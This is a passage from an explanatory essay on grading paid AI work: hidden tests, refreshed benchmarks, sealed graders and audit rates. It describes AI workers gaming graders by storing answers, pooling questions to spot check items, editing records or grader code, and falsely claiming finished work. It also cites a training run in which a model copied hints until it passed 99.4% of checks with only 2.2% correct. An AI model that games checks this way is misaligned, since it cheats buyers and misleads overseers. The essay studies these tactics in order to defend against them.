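An honest program usually scores about the same on the published and hidden sets, so the worker gets back a score it already knew and learns almost nothing about the hidden invoices. An answer table scores 100% on the published set and zero on the hidden one, so the worker learns that it has failed, which uses up part of the budget. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of queries the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the budget for overfitted queries grows more slowly than the square of that size.

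An experiment demonstrated the problem using random data that no method could predict better than a coin toss. An analyst who used an ordinary hidden set of 10,000 records to help choose 500 variables got a reported accuracy of over 63%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting. However, its answers could be off by up to 0.04, and the experiment used looser settings than the proof requires.

Thresholdout suits practice scores better than payment, because noise in a payment decision would leave some honest workers unpaid by chance. If many workers share the budget, a rival could also use it up by submitting answer tables until the operator had to stop answering anyone.

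### Workers who compare notes

Some jobs require the operator to show workers the test questions. An AI agent that answers customers' emails, for example, has to read each email. Crowdsourcing platforms, which pay people for large numbers of small tasks, face the same problem and often mix in check questions whose answers they already know. A worker who can't tell which questions are checks has to answer them all carefully.

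Workers can find the checks by comparing the questions they receive. Suppose the operator has 100 check questions and gives each worker ten at random, along with ordinary questions that only that worker receives. Any question that two workers have both seen must be a check. Ten workers who pool their lists will identify about 26 of the 100 checks, and 30 workers will identify about 82. They can then answer those checks carefully and put little effort into the other questions.

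AI workers make it easier to identify check questions by their repetition, since one firm can run hundreds of copies and store every question they receive. The operator could also give some ordinary questions to several workers, so that repetition no longer identifies a check, but it would then pay more than once for the same answer. It could also write more check questions or replace the ones workers discover.

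### What hiding cannot fix

Hidden tests miss the same faults as the visible tests when both sets leave out the same cases. If the person who wrote the specification forgot about refunds, both sets will probably omit them, and 1,000 hidden invoices would miss a fault in handling refunds just as 20 did. The 0.95^m calculation fails here because it assumes that every new item gives the program another chance to go wrong, but a program that mishandles only refunds will pass any number of invoices that don't include a refund. Real invoices that the buyer collected independently are more likely to reveal the fault than another thousand from the same generator.

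Workers can also prepare for a type of test without knowing any of its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 language models on the general-knowledge exam MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. For the same amount of computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same additional training on similar questions, the gap disappeared.

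The format of the questions mattered too. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, the format MMLU uses. Memorising particular questions would not explain why changing the format produced an advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest giving every model the same practice before comparing them. An operator can similarly give all workers the same large practice set, so that scores depend less on who has seen that kind of test before.

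New test problems don't prevent this kind of preparation. *BeyondBench* (2025) uses a program to generate its reasoning problems. When researchers trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the same generator but a different random starting point, its accuracy rose from 36.12% to 57.4%.

Training like this isn't necessarily gaming, because a worker that practises on 66,000 generated invoices may become good at reading invoices, which is what the buyer wants. The training becomes a problem if the generator produces only clean digital documents while the buyer's suppliers send crooked scans. The worker's score then rises faster than its usefulness, even though no hidden items have leaked.

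### Good work that hidden tests refuse

Hidden tests can also harm honest workers, who can't see why they failed. In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs with hidden tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), its model o3 had failed to solve 138 of the problems consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them:

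| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The test requires a particular implementation | 35.5% | It imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions |
| The test checks something the description leaves out | 18.8% | The description covers one of three bugs, and the tests cover all three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

OpenAI found the 59.4% among problems it chose because o3 had trouble with them. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 are faulty. OpenAI had created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates to remove problems like these.

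OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement, and attributes the faults to how the tasks were drawn from real software projects. OpenAI's models compete on these benchmarks, so the company has an interest in blaming the tests for failures. The first audit also examined only problems that o3 often failed, so it was much better suited to finding correct work that the tests reject than bad work that they accept.

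An overly strict test can favour workers who have seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. An equally skilled worker without that memory would probably have written a sensible solution and failed. The tests were hidden, but the bug reports and fixes they came from had been public for years.

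Benchmarks built from old software projects may have worse tests than an operator would write for its own jobs. But if 30% of invoice jobs had tests that no honest program could pass, an honest worker's expected profit would fall from $6 to $3. The operator would have to raise the price from $10 to about $14.29 to restore that profit. The buyer, who values a working program at $15, would then gain 71 cents.

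Hidden written criteria can cause similar trouble. Heiner and colleagues deliberately leave their requests incomplete to test whether an agent notices risks that nobody mentioned. Of the 374 criteria that can fail an attempt, 203 concern something other than whether the code works. The best of 19 models met all the required criteria in 52.2% of its attempts. A buyer may well want a password manager that doesn't display passwords in plain text, even if the request never said so. But if payment depends on such things, the specification should at least tell workers that the operator will judge security, honesty about what they checked and other general standards.

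The judgements are also uncertain. In the same paper, three AI graders each agreed with a software engineer on 85% to 86% of the criteria, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. A task has about six required criteria on average. If a grader had a 5% chance of wrongly failing good work on each criterion, and these errors were independent, it would reject about a quarter of perfect submissions.

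Time limits can cause false rejections as well. In Arjmandi's experiment, agents ran out of time in 81 runs, but in 22 of those they had already written code that passed the hidden tests. Arjmandi graded whatever the agents had written when time ran out. A contract that treats every timeout as a failure would have rejected all 81 runs, including the 22 with passing code.

An operator can limit these losses by letting workers appeal to a reviewer who compares the refused work with the specification. Suppose the worker pays a $3 fee and gets it back if the appeal succeeds. An honest worker with a correct program has good reason to appeal, while a worker whose program only games the tests would expect to lose another $3. Appeals are therefore a better remedy for false rejections than unlimited retries, which help both kinds of worker.

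But reviews can easily cost more than the work. With 20 hidden items and the error rate assumed above, about 9.5% of honest programs would fail. If a review costs $20 and every affected worker appeals, the operator pays an average of about $1.90 per honest job, which is more than a third of the buyer's $5 gain. The expense is easier to justify when the reviewer also repairs the faulty test, since later workers won't need to appeal against it.

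The reviewer has to explain the decision without revealing the test. It can tell the worker that the program mishandled refunds, which the specification mentions, and keep the invoice secret. If a fair explanation requires showing the invoice, the operator should stop using that invoice as a hidden item.

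## Graders that change over time

A hidden invoice stops working as a test once workers know its answer, so an operator that runs the same job for months has to replace its tests. It can write new items of the same kind, change the mix of items, or change what counts as an acceptable answer. Each change defeats different ways of gaming the grader.

### Three kinds of change

The distribution of items is the mix from which the operator draws its tests, such as 80% plain invoices and 20% refunds.

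| Change | In the invoice job | What stops working | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from the same distribution | Twenty new invoices from the same generator | Stored answers, and answers worked out from earlier scores | Ignoring refunds, if the generator never produces one |
| A new distribution of items | Crooked scans and refunds join the clean documents | Programs built only for the old mix | Copying the answers from the grader's machine |
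| New acceptance criteria | The AI judge must find proof in the buyer's records before it credits a claim | Confident reports of unfinished work | Editing the records or the grader's code |

The shopping agents on Bittensor that matched each query to a stored product number would have failed on new queries, even ordinary ones. An agent tuned to the contest's usual kinds of query would have still worked on new queries of those kinds, but would have failed if the mix of kinds had changed. None of the three changes secures a grading machine that workers can break into.

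A new mix also has to resemble what the buyer needs. If the operator adds handwritten Japanese invoices but the buyer has no Japanese suppliers, honest workers will spend money on a skill this buyer doesn't need and charge more for the job.

### Why a secret test can widen the work

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a game between an evaluator, who chooses the tests, and a developer, who decides what its AI model should be good at. A task in this game can be a whole kind of test, such as reading refunds, rather than a single invoice. The set of all tasks, F, includes some that the evaluator doesn't know about. Each task's weight, μ, is its share of real use. The evaluator wants a high weighted average score across F but can measure only some of the tasks.

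The game has three steps:

1. The evaluator announces how it will score models and how it will pick tasks, possibly at random.
2. The developer chooses its model.
3. The evaluator picks the tasks and publishes the score, which is the developer's reward.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer maximises its model's score on that list. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any incomplete list, there is a possible case in which the resulting model serves users worse than another would. Their proof takes a model that isn't the best on the list and supposes that it is so good at one unlisted task that this outweighs everything else. This is a worst case and doesn't show that published lists usually fail. If the program that best reads the 20 published invoices is also the best at reading all the others, workers who aim for a high score on those 20 still give the buyer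 what it wants.

Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list secret and scores the developer on one task drawn from it at random. The developer maximises its expected score, given its own belief about what the list contains. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4B × TV(μ, belief)

B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on one task. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of weights. If 70% of the buyer's invoices are plain, 20% are refunds and 10% are in a foreign currency, but the worker expects 80%, 10% and 10%, then TV is 0.1. If scores range from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.4.

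The loss can never exceed B, so this limit is uninformative once TV reaches a quarter. The steps of the proof support a tighter limit of 2B × TV, which would halve the figure to 0.2.

The formula depends on what the worker believes the tests contain, even if that belief is wrong. Suppose the operator forgot about refunds, and handling them would add $1 to the cost of an honest program. A worker that thinks there is more than a 10% chance of losing its $10 fee by mishandling a refund will still handle refunds. Keeping the tests secret can therefore get the buyer features that no test checks, as long as workers know about needs the operator missed and expect the operator to know about them too.

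Keeping the list secret matters more than drawing from it at random. A worker that maximizes only its average score would make the same choice if the operator graded it on the whole secret list, because its expected score would be the same. The random draw helps when the game repeats, because it limits how much of the list each round reveals.

### What workers learn from each round

In the repeated game, the evaluator draws k tasks each round, scores the model by its average result on them, and lets the developer see the tasks. If a model's scores on different tasks have variance σ², their average over k tasks has variance of about σ²/k. With σ = 0.4, the standard deviation is 40 percentage points for one task and 10 for the average of 16. The evaluator therefore wants a large k to score the model accurately.

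But the developer learns more about the list from every task it is shown. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with the correct weights and updates them as it sees tasks. After seeing m tasks, it gives a weight of m/(m + |F|) to what it has seen, where |F| is the total number of tasks, and the rest to its starting belief. With 400 tasks and three shown each round, that weight is 7% after ten rounds and 43% after 100.

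The loss is at most 4B times this weight. But learning about the evaluator's tasks does harm only if they are unrepresentative of the buyer's. If a worker discovers that a fifth of the hidden invoices are refunds, and a fifth of the buyer's invoices are too, it will build the right program.

The evaluator can therefore correct its own mix of tests. In each round of the model, it finds a gap in its coverage, perhaps through users' complaints, and is more likely to find larger gaps. It then moves a fraction ρ of its testing towards that gap. The initial error shrinks by a factor of (1 − ρ) each round, so with ρ = 0.1 it halves in about seven rounds. Some error remains because the evaluator finds gaps at random and fills them imprecisely.

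Correction also makes the developer's knowledge out of date. Tasks it saw more than about 1/ρ rounds ago describe a mix that the evaluator has mostly abandoned, so m levels off at k/ρ. Putting this into m/(m + |F|) gives k/(ρ|F| + k). Truong and colleagues add the variance to get a cost per round:

L(k) = σ²/k + k/(ρ|F| + k)

To find the best k, write a for ρ|F| and set the derivative to zero, so that σ²/k² = a/(a + k)². Taking square roots gives σ(a + k) = k√a, and therefore

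k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

This holds if ρ|F| is greater than σ². With 400 tasks, ρ = 0.1 and σ = 0.4, the best number is about 2.7 tasks a round:

| Tasks shown per round | Variance | Leakage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.024 | 0.184 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.070 | 0.123 |
| 7 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.172 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.333 | 0.341 |

An evaluator that corrects its mix faster can afford to show more. At ρ = 0.4, the best number rises to about 5.2.

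The formula isn't precise enough to set k exactly. The theorem on leakage has a factor of 4B, the discussion below it uses 2 instead, and the formula for L(k) has neither. Restoring the 4B with B equal to 1 lowers k* from 2.7 to 1.3. L(k) also treats one unit of score variance as equally bad as one unit of lost quality, and buyers have no particular reason to accept that weighting.

### A simulation built on exam results

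Truong and colleagues simulated the game using the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They estimated eight underlying skills from the pattern of right and wrong answers, then built a pool of 400 tasks, each drawing on some of these skills. The simulated evaluator knows only four of the skills, so it can use only 90 of the 400 tasks. The developer has a fixed budget to divide among the skills.

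In the single-round game, publishing more of the 90 tasks couldn't make up for the four missing skills. Under random secret testing, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough of its own data produced a model close to the best possible.

Without correction, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator showed more tasks. With correction, it rose at first and then fell. The total loss was about 90 times as large in the worst settings as in the best. The worst settings combined many published tasks with slow correction, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default. They give the example of HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, which added only about 20 in five years.

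The formula for k* predicted the simulated optimum poorly. At ρ = 0.01 it gave 9.7 tasks a round, but the best number in the simulation was 3. At ρ = 0.1 it gave 11.5 and the best number was 34, though the cost curve there was so flat that the choice hardly mattered. These runs also set σ to about 1.4, but scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5.

The answers came from real AI models, but the developer was simulated and responded to incentives exactly as the theory assumes. The results show how large the effects could be if firms behaved that way, but they aren't evidence that firms do.

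### From a benchmark to a paid job

The model assumes that developers actually improve at whatever the evaluator measures. It therefore covers a worker that learns to read only clean invoices because the tests contain no others, but not one that prints stored answers or edits the grader, since neither has improved at anything. However well the operator balances its mix, it also needs fresh items to guard against stored answers and a secure machine to protect the grader.

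The advice to use about three tasks a round also doesn't suit a pass/fail payment. In the earlier example, a program that got 95% of invoices right was more profitable than honest work unless the operator used at least seven hidden items. With 400 tasks and σ = 0.4, k* is at most about 8.2, even if the operator replaces its whole mix every round.

A paying operator can usually avoid this trade-off because it doesn't have to show workers the tests. It can run 45 tests and return only a verdict. In the model, k sets both how accurate the score is and how much leaks, but an operator that hides its tests can choose the two separately. The trade-off remains for jobs such as answering customers' emails, where the worker has to see the questions.

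Leakage gets much worse when workers share what they see. If one firm sees three tasks a round and ρ is 0.1, it puts at most about 7% of the weight on the tasks it has seen. Ten firms that see different tasks and pool them put 43% of the weight on the tasks they have seen.

Workers can also find out whether the operator really tests refunds. A worker with hundreds of invoice jobs can leave the refund code out of one program, risking a single $10 fee. If that program and the next few pass, it can leave the code out of every later job and save $1 each time. A developer with one flagship model and one public ranking risks more by trying this, so hidden tests with gaps in their coverage probably deter gaming for longer on a leaderboard than in a market for small jobs.

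In one respect, a buyer has an easier task than the evaluator in the model. Nobody knows the right weights for everything society wants from AI, but a company can count how many of last year's invoices were refunds. It can then draw its hidden tests from those invoices and start with roughly the right mix of cases.

### Hiding how much each measure counts

An operator can also publish everything it measures but keep secret how much each measure will affect the fee. As early as 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued that people preparing for civil service exams would study the whole subject if they couldn't know which part the exam would cover. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when the benefits of this kind of secrecy outweigh its drawbacks. One of its examples is U.S. News magazine's law school ranking, which published its weights. Some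 schools raised their scores by admitting fewer full-time students or creating make-work jobs for their own graduates.

In their model, a worker divides its effort between two activities and finds one of them easier. The employer wants both done but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier. If the employer announces fixed rates of pay for each activity, or even a menu of rates to choose from, at least one of the two types of worker will do only the activity it finds easier.

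Suppose instead that the employer tosses a coin after the work is done and pays mostly, or only, for the activity that wins. A worker that has neglected one activity might then earn very little. If it dislikes risk, it will insure itself by doing some of each. The table applies their equations to a worker that finds one activity 20% more costly than the other and earns $1 for each unit of whichever measure wins:

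| Dislike of risk (r) | Effort on the easier activity | Effort on the harder activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | All of it | None |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The worker has to be paid for bearing this risk, and Ederer and colleagues prove that the coin toss is worse than fixed rates if any of these holds:

- the employer knows which activity the worker finds easier;
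- the worker finds both equally easy, unless the errors in the two measures are perfectly correlated;
- the worker doesn't dislike risk enough to do some of both;
- the employer's wish for balance is no stronger than the worker's preference for one activity.

The coin toss is the better scheme when the worker has only a slight preference that the employer can't see. It is also better when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the measures contain little error, or when the errors in the two measures are so small or so closely correlated that paying for both would hardly reduce the worker's risk.

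A firm that runs thousands of small AI jobs is probably close to the top row of the table, because its gains and losses on separate coin tosses even out. An operator could prevent this by tossing one coin for a whole month's work. That would strengthen the incentive, but it would also expose a small honest firm to a bad month that a large one could survive.

Ederer and colleagues consider only pay that rises linearly with each measure, and a pass/fail grader doesn't work that way. If the operator rejects any program that fails either the accuracy check or the readability check, a worker that ignores readability loses its whole fee, even if it doesn't mind risk. When both checks are cheap, running both is simpler than hiding which one will count.

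### Benchmarks that keep adding questions

Public benchmarks have tried refreshing their questions regularly for several years. LiveBench (2024) launched with 18 kinds of task in six categories, including maths, coding and data analysis. It planned to add questions every month, drawn from recent news, research papers and film synopses, and to add harder kinds of task over time, which would change the distribution of tasks as well as the individual questions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *LiveBench* page, the organisers replace all the questions every six months and delay releasing the newest ones.

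Refreshing a test can introduce new faults. In June 2024, LiveBench withdrew one of its reasoning tasks because answers were parsed ambiguously, which made the results misleading. The organisers of a leaderboard can delete a faulty task and recalculate everyone's score, but in a market, a worker that had already lost its fee over the task would need the operator to reopen the job.

A later revision aimed to stop developers from tuning models to the public tests. AIgazine reported that Claude Opus 4.5 led the new ranking with 76.20, ahead of GPT-5.1 Codex Max with 75.63 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 75.22. These models date from late 2025. AIgazine also claimed that the ranking now reflects actual use, but scores alone can't establish that.

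LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, gives the contest date of every problem, so a tester can use only problems published after a model's training data ends. systems-analysis.ru lists LiveCodeBench's sixth version as the latest public release on 10 July 2026. If a model's training data extends past the date of the last problem in that version, testing it this way requires newer problems.

*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) uses questions from recent news to test AI systems that search the web. New events suit this well because a model can't have memorised an answer that didn't exist when its developer trained it. New invoices are less helpful because next month's look much like last month's. A program can't pass on new ones with an answer table, but the operator learns little about whether it can handle an unfamiliar layout.

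### How often a grader has to change

The subtle shortcut in the earlier example costs $400 to find and saves $3 a job compared with honest work, so it pays for itself after 134 jobs. If the operator changes the grader every 100 jobs so that the shortcut stops working, searching for it loses money.

The operator doesn't know which shortcuts workers have found, so a new version of the grader may leave them intact. If each version has a 50% chance of breaking a given shortcut, the shortcut lasts for two versions on average. The operator then has to change the grader about every 66 jobs. It also has to count together the jobs of all firms that might share the shortcut, because ten firms with 20 jobs each can split the $400.

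If a new version costs the operator $150, changing it every 66 jobs adds about $2.27 to the cost of each job, nearly half of the buyer's $5 gain. This cost gets much higher as AI systems get better at finding faults. If the search costs $40 instead of $400, the operator has to release a new version every 13 jobs, at a cost of more than $11 a job, even if each version always breaks the shortcut. Better models might also make new tests cheaper to write, but if the cost of searching falls faster than the cost of writing tests, the operator can't rely on frequent changes alone.

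Some changes to a grader stay effective longer than others. Suppose an AI judge favours answers with headings and bullet points. The operator could tell the judge to ignore formatting, but workers would then look for wording that still sways it. Removing headings and bullet points before the judge sees the answer permanently stops formatting from affecting the grade. Similarly, a judge that checks the database for a refund doesn't need a new instruction each time workers find a more convincing way to claim they issued one.

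Developers face the same choice when they train a model against a written list of criteria. They can compare the model's latest answers with its earlier ones, look for habits that raise the score without improving the work, and add a criterion against each habit. If they change the criteria halfway through, they can regrade or discard the old attempts without anyone losing a fee, whereas an operator that regrades or discards delivered work changes what it owes.

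### What change costs

Scores from different versions of a grader aren't directly comparable. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) recorded several changes to a set of game-like tests for AI. The human baseline for each level became the median player instead of the second best. The cap on a level's score rose from 1.0 to 1.15 times the human baseline, and new versions replaced several of the games. A model that played equally well before and after that date could get different scores.

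If an operator refreshes its grader's tests and the acceptance rate falls from 90% to 80%, the new tests may be harder, or the old ones may have been passing gamed work. The operator can run previously accepted programs through the new grader, but if many fail, either explanation still fits. Running a few reference programs that nobody tuned to the old tests helps separate the two. If these pass as easily as before and the accepted programs don't, specialisation or gaming becomes the more likely explanation.

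Honest workers also bear a risk, because they may have built their systems around the old standard. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a mid-job change makes the operator refuse a good program. An honest worker's average profit falls from $6 to $5, and the price would have to rise from $10 to about $11.11 to restore it. A large firm can treat this as a cost of business, but a refusal could use up all the money of a firm with one big job. Frequent changes may therefore drive out small workers, even good ones.

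The most serious problem arises when the operator can choose the standard after seeing the work. By adding a requirement that the program fails, it saves $10, and if it keeps the program, it also gets $15 of value for free. Ederer and colleagues mention a version of their scheme in which the employer decides afterward which measure to reward, and they find that it balances effort in much the same way. But that employer still has to choose between two formulas the worker knew about. An operator that can invent a new criterion isn't limited in this way, and a worker who sees only a refusal can't tell whether the operator improved the test or made up an excuse not to pay.

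### Sealing a version before work starts

An operator could keep its tests secret and still bind itself to them. OKX's evaluators submit sealed votes on disputed jobs and open them later, and the same method would work for a whole grader:

1. Before it posts the job, the operator fixes the pool of hidden tests, the pass mark, the weights, and any AI judge's instructions and model version.
2. It adds a long random string and runs everything through a hash function, a calculation that produces a short fingerprint. Changing even one character produces a different fingerprint.
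3. It publishes the fingerprint with the job.
4. After the worker submits, a random number that neither side controls selects the tests from the pool.
5. If the worker disputes the verdict, the operator opens the package for a neutral reviewer, who recomputes the fingerprint and runs the grader again.

The random string prevents a worker from guessing the package's contents by computing the fingerprint of each likely possibility until one matches. The random number keeps the operator from picking tests that a program is likely to fail. The operator also has to publish exactly one fingerprint per job, since otherwise it could publish fingerprints for both a strict version and a lenient one, then reveal whichever it preferred.

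*From Code to Playable Systems* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can create video games, already uses part of this order of work. Its builders finalize the written contract for each task before anyone writes the evaluator. They then try the evaluator on an untouched starter project and on deliberately broken games, and rewrite any task that misses their thresholds. They hide the evaluator from the agent during a run and never release their reference games. Their aim is a sound benchmark rather than protection for a paid worker, but an operator that sealed its grader would want to run the same checks first, because it couldn't repair the grader afterwards.

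Opening a package uses up the tests inside it. If the operator showed every worker the 20 tests that decided its job, and never reused them, a pool of 500 would last for 25 jobs. The pool lasts much longer if the operator shows the tests only to a reviewer, and only when a worker disputes the result.

A seal proves that the operator didn't change the grader, but it doesn't prove that the grader was fair. If the package required a file name that the specification never mentioned, the fingerprint would still match. A seal also doesn't stop an AI judge from giving identical work different scores, and the reviewer can't run the judge again if the company that provides it withdraws that version of the model.

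Sealing also delays repairs. If the operator discovers a shortcut while 300 invoice jobs are open, it has already promised to grade all 300 with the faulty version and could pay up to $3,000 for worthless programs. Shorter jobs and smaller batches limit the possible loss, since the operator can correct the grader for every job it hasn't yet posted.

The operator could safely apply some repairs to open jobs. If a worker has to pass every test, removing a faulty one can't hurt it, so the operator could reserve the right to remove tests but not to add them. If the worker instead needs an average score of 90%, removing a test can make it fail. A program that passed nine tests out of ten would drop to eight out of nine, or 89%, if the operator removed one that it passed. The operator can avoid this by paying for any program that passes either with or without the removed test.

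## Audits of accepted work and of the grader

Operators can't tell from the grader's verdicts that a shortcut exists, but they can find out through two kinds of audit. In a work audit, someone gives a sample of accepted submissions a stronger and more expensive check than the grader did. In a grader audit, someone deliberately tries to get worthless work accepted, so that the operator can fix the fault before workers exploit it.

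### What the grader's records cannot show

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that when an automatic checker supplies the reward in AI training, the checker's verdicts alone can't reveal whether it has accepted wrong answers. The proof compares a case where every accepted answer is right with one where some are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so training leaves the same record of questions, answers, scores and changes to the model. Anyone who monitors only that record, however many verdicts it contains, must reach the same conclusion in both cases, so they will either raise a false alarm in the first or miss the errors in the second.

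The proof assumes that the monitor knows nothing else about the task. An operator who knows that an invoice's rows should add up to its total can spot some wrong answers without an audit, but this check is a new test, which the operator might as well add to the grader.

In an experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each question came with a hint in which only those two digits were right, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct.

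### How many audits deter gaming

In the invoice job, gaming earns the worker $9 and honest work earns $6. Suppose the operator audits each accepted program with probability p, and an audit detects gaming with probability d. A worker whose gaming comes to light loses the $10 payment and pays a further penalty F. The expected profit from gaming is then

$9 − p × d × ($10 + F)

This falls to $6, the profit from honest work, when p × d equals 3 / (10 + F). So p × d must be at least 0.30 with no further penalty, or at least 0.05 with a penalty of $50.

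In a 1968 study of crime and punishment, the economist Gary Becker set out the general rule that a rational person doesn't offend if the probability of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. Because audits cost money and penalties cost little to impose, the rule seems to favour rare audits and very large penalties.

False accusations limit how far an operator can take this. If an audit wrongly condemns an honest program with probability f, honest work also becomes less profitable, and the condition for deterrence becomes

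p × (d − f) × ($10 + F) ≥ $3

The table gives the lowest audit rate that deters gaming at each penalty. It assumes that d is 0.9, f is 0.01 and an audit costs $20.

| Penalty beyond the $10 | Accepted jobs audited | Audit cost per job | Honest jobs per false accusation | Jobs' worth of honest profit lost to one accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 33.7% | $6.74 | About 300 | 1.7 |
| $50 | 5.6% | $1.12 | About 1,800 | 10 |
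| $200 | 1.6% | $0.32 | About 6,200 | 35 |
| $1,000 | 0.33% | $0.07 | About 30,000 | 168 |

With no further penalty, the audits cost more than the buyer's whole gain of $5 a job. A higher penalty makes them affordable without costing honest workers more on average. In every row, honest workers lose 3f / (d − f) dollars a job to false accusations, or about 3 cents. As the penalty rises, false accusations become rarer, but each one costs the worker more. A firm with 100,000 jobs a year can absorb three false accusations at $1,010 each. A firm with 200 jobs a year makes $1,200 in profit, and one false accusation would take most of it.

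A less accurate audit is expensive for honest workers at any penalty. If f rises to 0.1, they lose about 38 cents a job, and as f approaches d, the loss grows without limit because the audit flags honest work almost as often as gaming. Large penalties also don't deter a firm beyond what it can pay, so a firm with $500 is deterred no more by a $10,000 penalty than by a $500 one. And an operator that keeps the penalties earns money from every accusation, including the false ones.

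### Random and announced audits

These calculations assume that workers can't predict which jobs the operator will audit. If they could, they would do those jobs honestly and game the rest.

Secrecy doesn't help if audits are too rare to deter gaming. Suppose the operator charges no further penalty, its audits always detect gaming, and it can audit only 15% of jobs. If it spreads the audits evenly, gaming still earns $7.50 on average, so workers game every job. If it announces that it will audit 30% of the invoices from one group of suppliers and none from the rest, workers have no reason to game the first group's invoices. If that group accounts for half the jobs, workers do half the jobs honestly, with the same number of audits.

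The economist Edward Lazear made this argument about speeding drivers and school exams. When there are too few police to deter speeding everywhere, announcing which roads they will patrol can at least deter it on those roads. Unlike the police, an operator can also stop posting the jobs it can't afford to audit.

### Unpaid earnings as security

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) applies Becker's rule to a market in which strangers earn money by running AI models on their own graphics cards. A worker could save electricity by running a smaller model than the buyer paid for. An auditor can check for this by replaying the job with the right model and comparing the answers. The market holds each payment for several days, and a worker caught cheating loses all the payments still held.

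Cheating doesn't pay if

p × d × (B + E) ≥ g

Here B is a bond that the worker posts on joining, E is its unpaid earnings, and g is what it gains by cheating on one job. If a worker does n jobs a day at price r and the market holds each payment for W days, then E = r × n × W. Lin and Zhang cautiously assume that cheating could save the worker as much as the whole price of a job, so g = r. With no bond, the market must audit at least 1 / (d × n × W) of the worker's jobs. That is a minimum of 1 / (d × W) audits a day, however many jobs the worker does. A busier worker has more unpaid earnings to lose, so the market can audit a smaller share of its work.

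With d = 0.9 and W = 7, the formula gives 0.16 audits a day. Lin and Zhang double this for safety to about 0.32, or roughly one replay every three days for each worker. In the invoice job, gaming gains only $3 on a price of $10, so the same formula and safety margin give about one audit every ten days.

New workers have almost nothing at stake, so the market audits them much more heavily. It always replays their first two jobs, then a gradually smaller share of later ones. A worker that does 2,000 jobs a day has about 21 jobs replayed before it has a full week's earnings to lose. If it cheats, loses its earnings and rejoins under a new name, it goes through the same heavy auditing again.

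Holding payments for longer doesn't make up for an inaccurate audit, because an honest worker then loses more to each false accusation. Lin and Zhang find that if d is 0.9 and honest workers will accept losing at most 1% of their income to false accusations, f can't exceed 0.9%. If f is 1%, no audit rate both deters cheating and keeps honest workers in the market.

These results depend on several assumptions:

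- workers care only about their average income, and count money next week the same as money today;
- audits finish before the market releases the payment;
- auditors don't collude with workers;
- the unpaid earnings are worth real money to the worker;
- cheating gains the worker nothing beyond the saved computation, such as money from selling buyers' private requests.

The deterrence is untested. Lin and Zhang sent 32 requests to BeeNet, a live network that holds earnings for seven days and says it audits by replay. Sixteen of the requests used settings that make a model always choose the most likely next word, and with those settings each of the two models they tried gave identical answers every time. That suggests replay can work when the hardware and settings match. All the answers came from one kind of graphics card, and Lin and Zhang consider the sample too small to estimate how often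 replay would wrongly flag honest workers.

Replay is much less useful for open-ended work. If the same model writes an invoice program twice, the two versions will probably differ even if both are good, so an auditor who demanded a match would falsely accuse nearly every honest worker. The auditor has to judge the result instead, for example by running the program on 200 of the buyer's own invoices and reading its code. These judgements are likely to be wrong more often than a replay on matching hardware. An auditor with d = 0.8 and f = 0.05 would cost honest invoice workers about 20 cents a job, which they could probably bear. But the errors may fall unevenly, because a worker that uses an unusual but valid method could be falsely accused for it repeatedly.

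### Choosing which work to audit

An operator looking for gaming only needs to audit accepted work, since it doesn't pay for the rest. Audits of refused work find false rejections, which workers can also report by appealing. The operator can audit some kinds of accepted work more often than others, but then has to correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates how much gaming there is.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 accepted programs look routine and 100 look suspicious. The operator audits 2% of the routine ones and half of the suspicious ones:

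| | Accepted | Audited | Gamed programs found | Weight of each find | Estimated gamed programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 18 | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Suspicious | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 40 |

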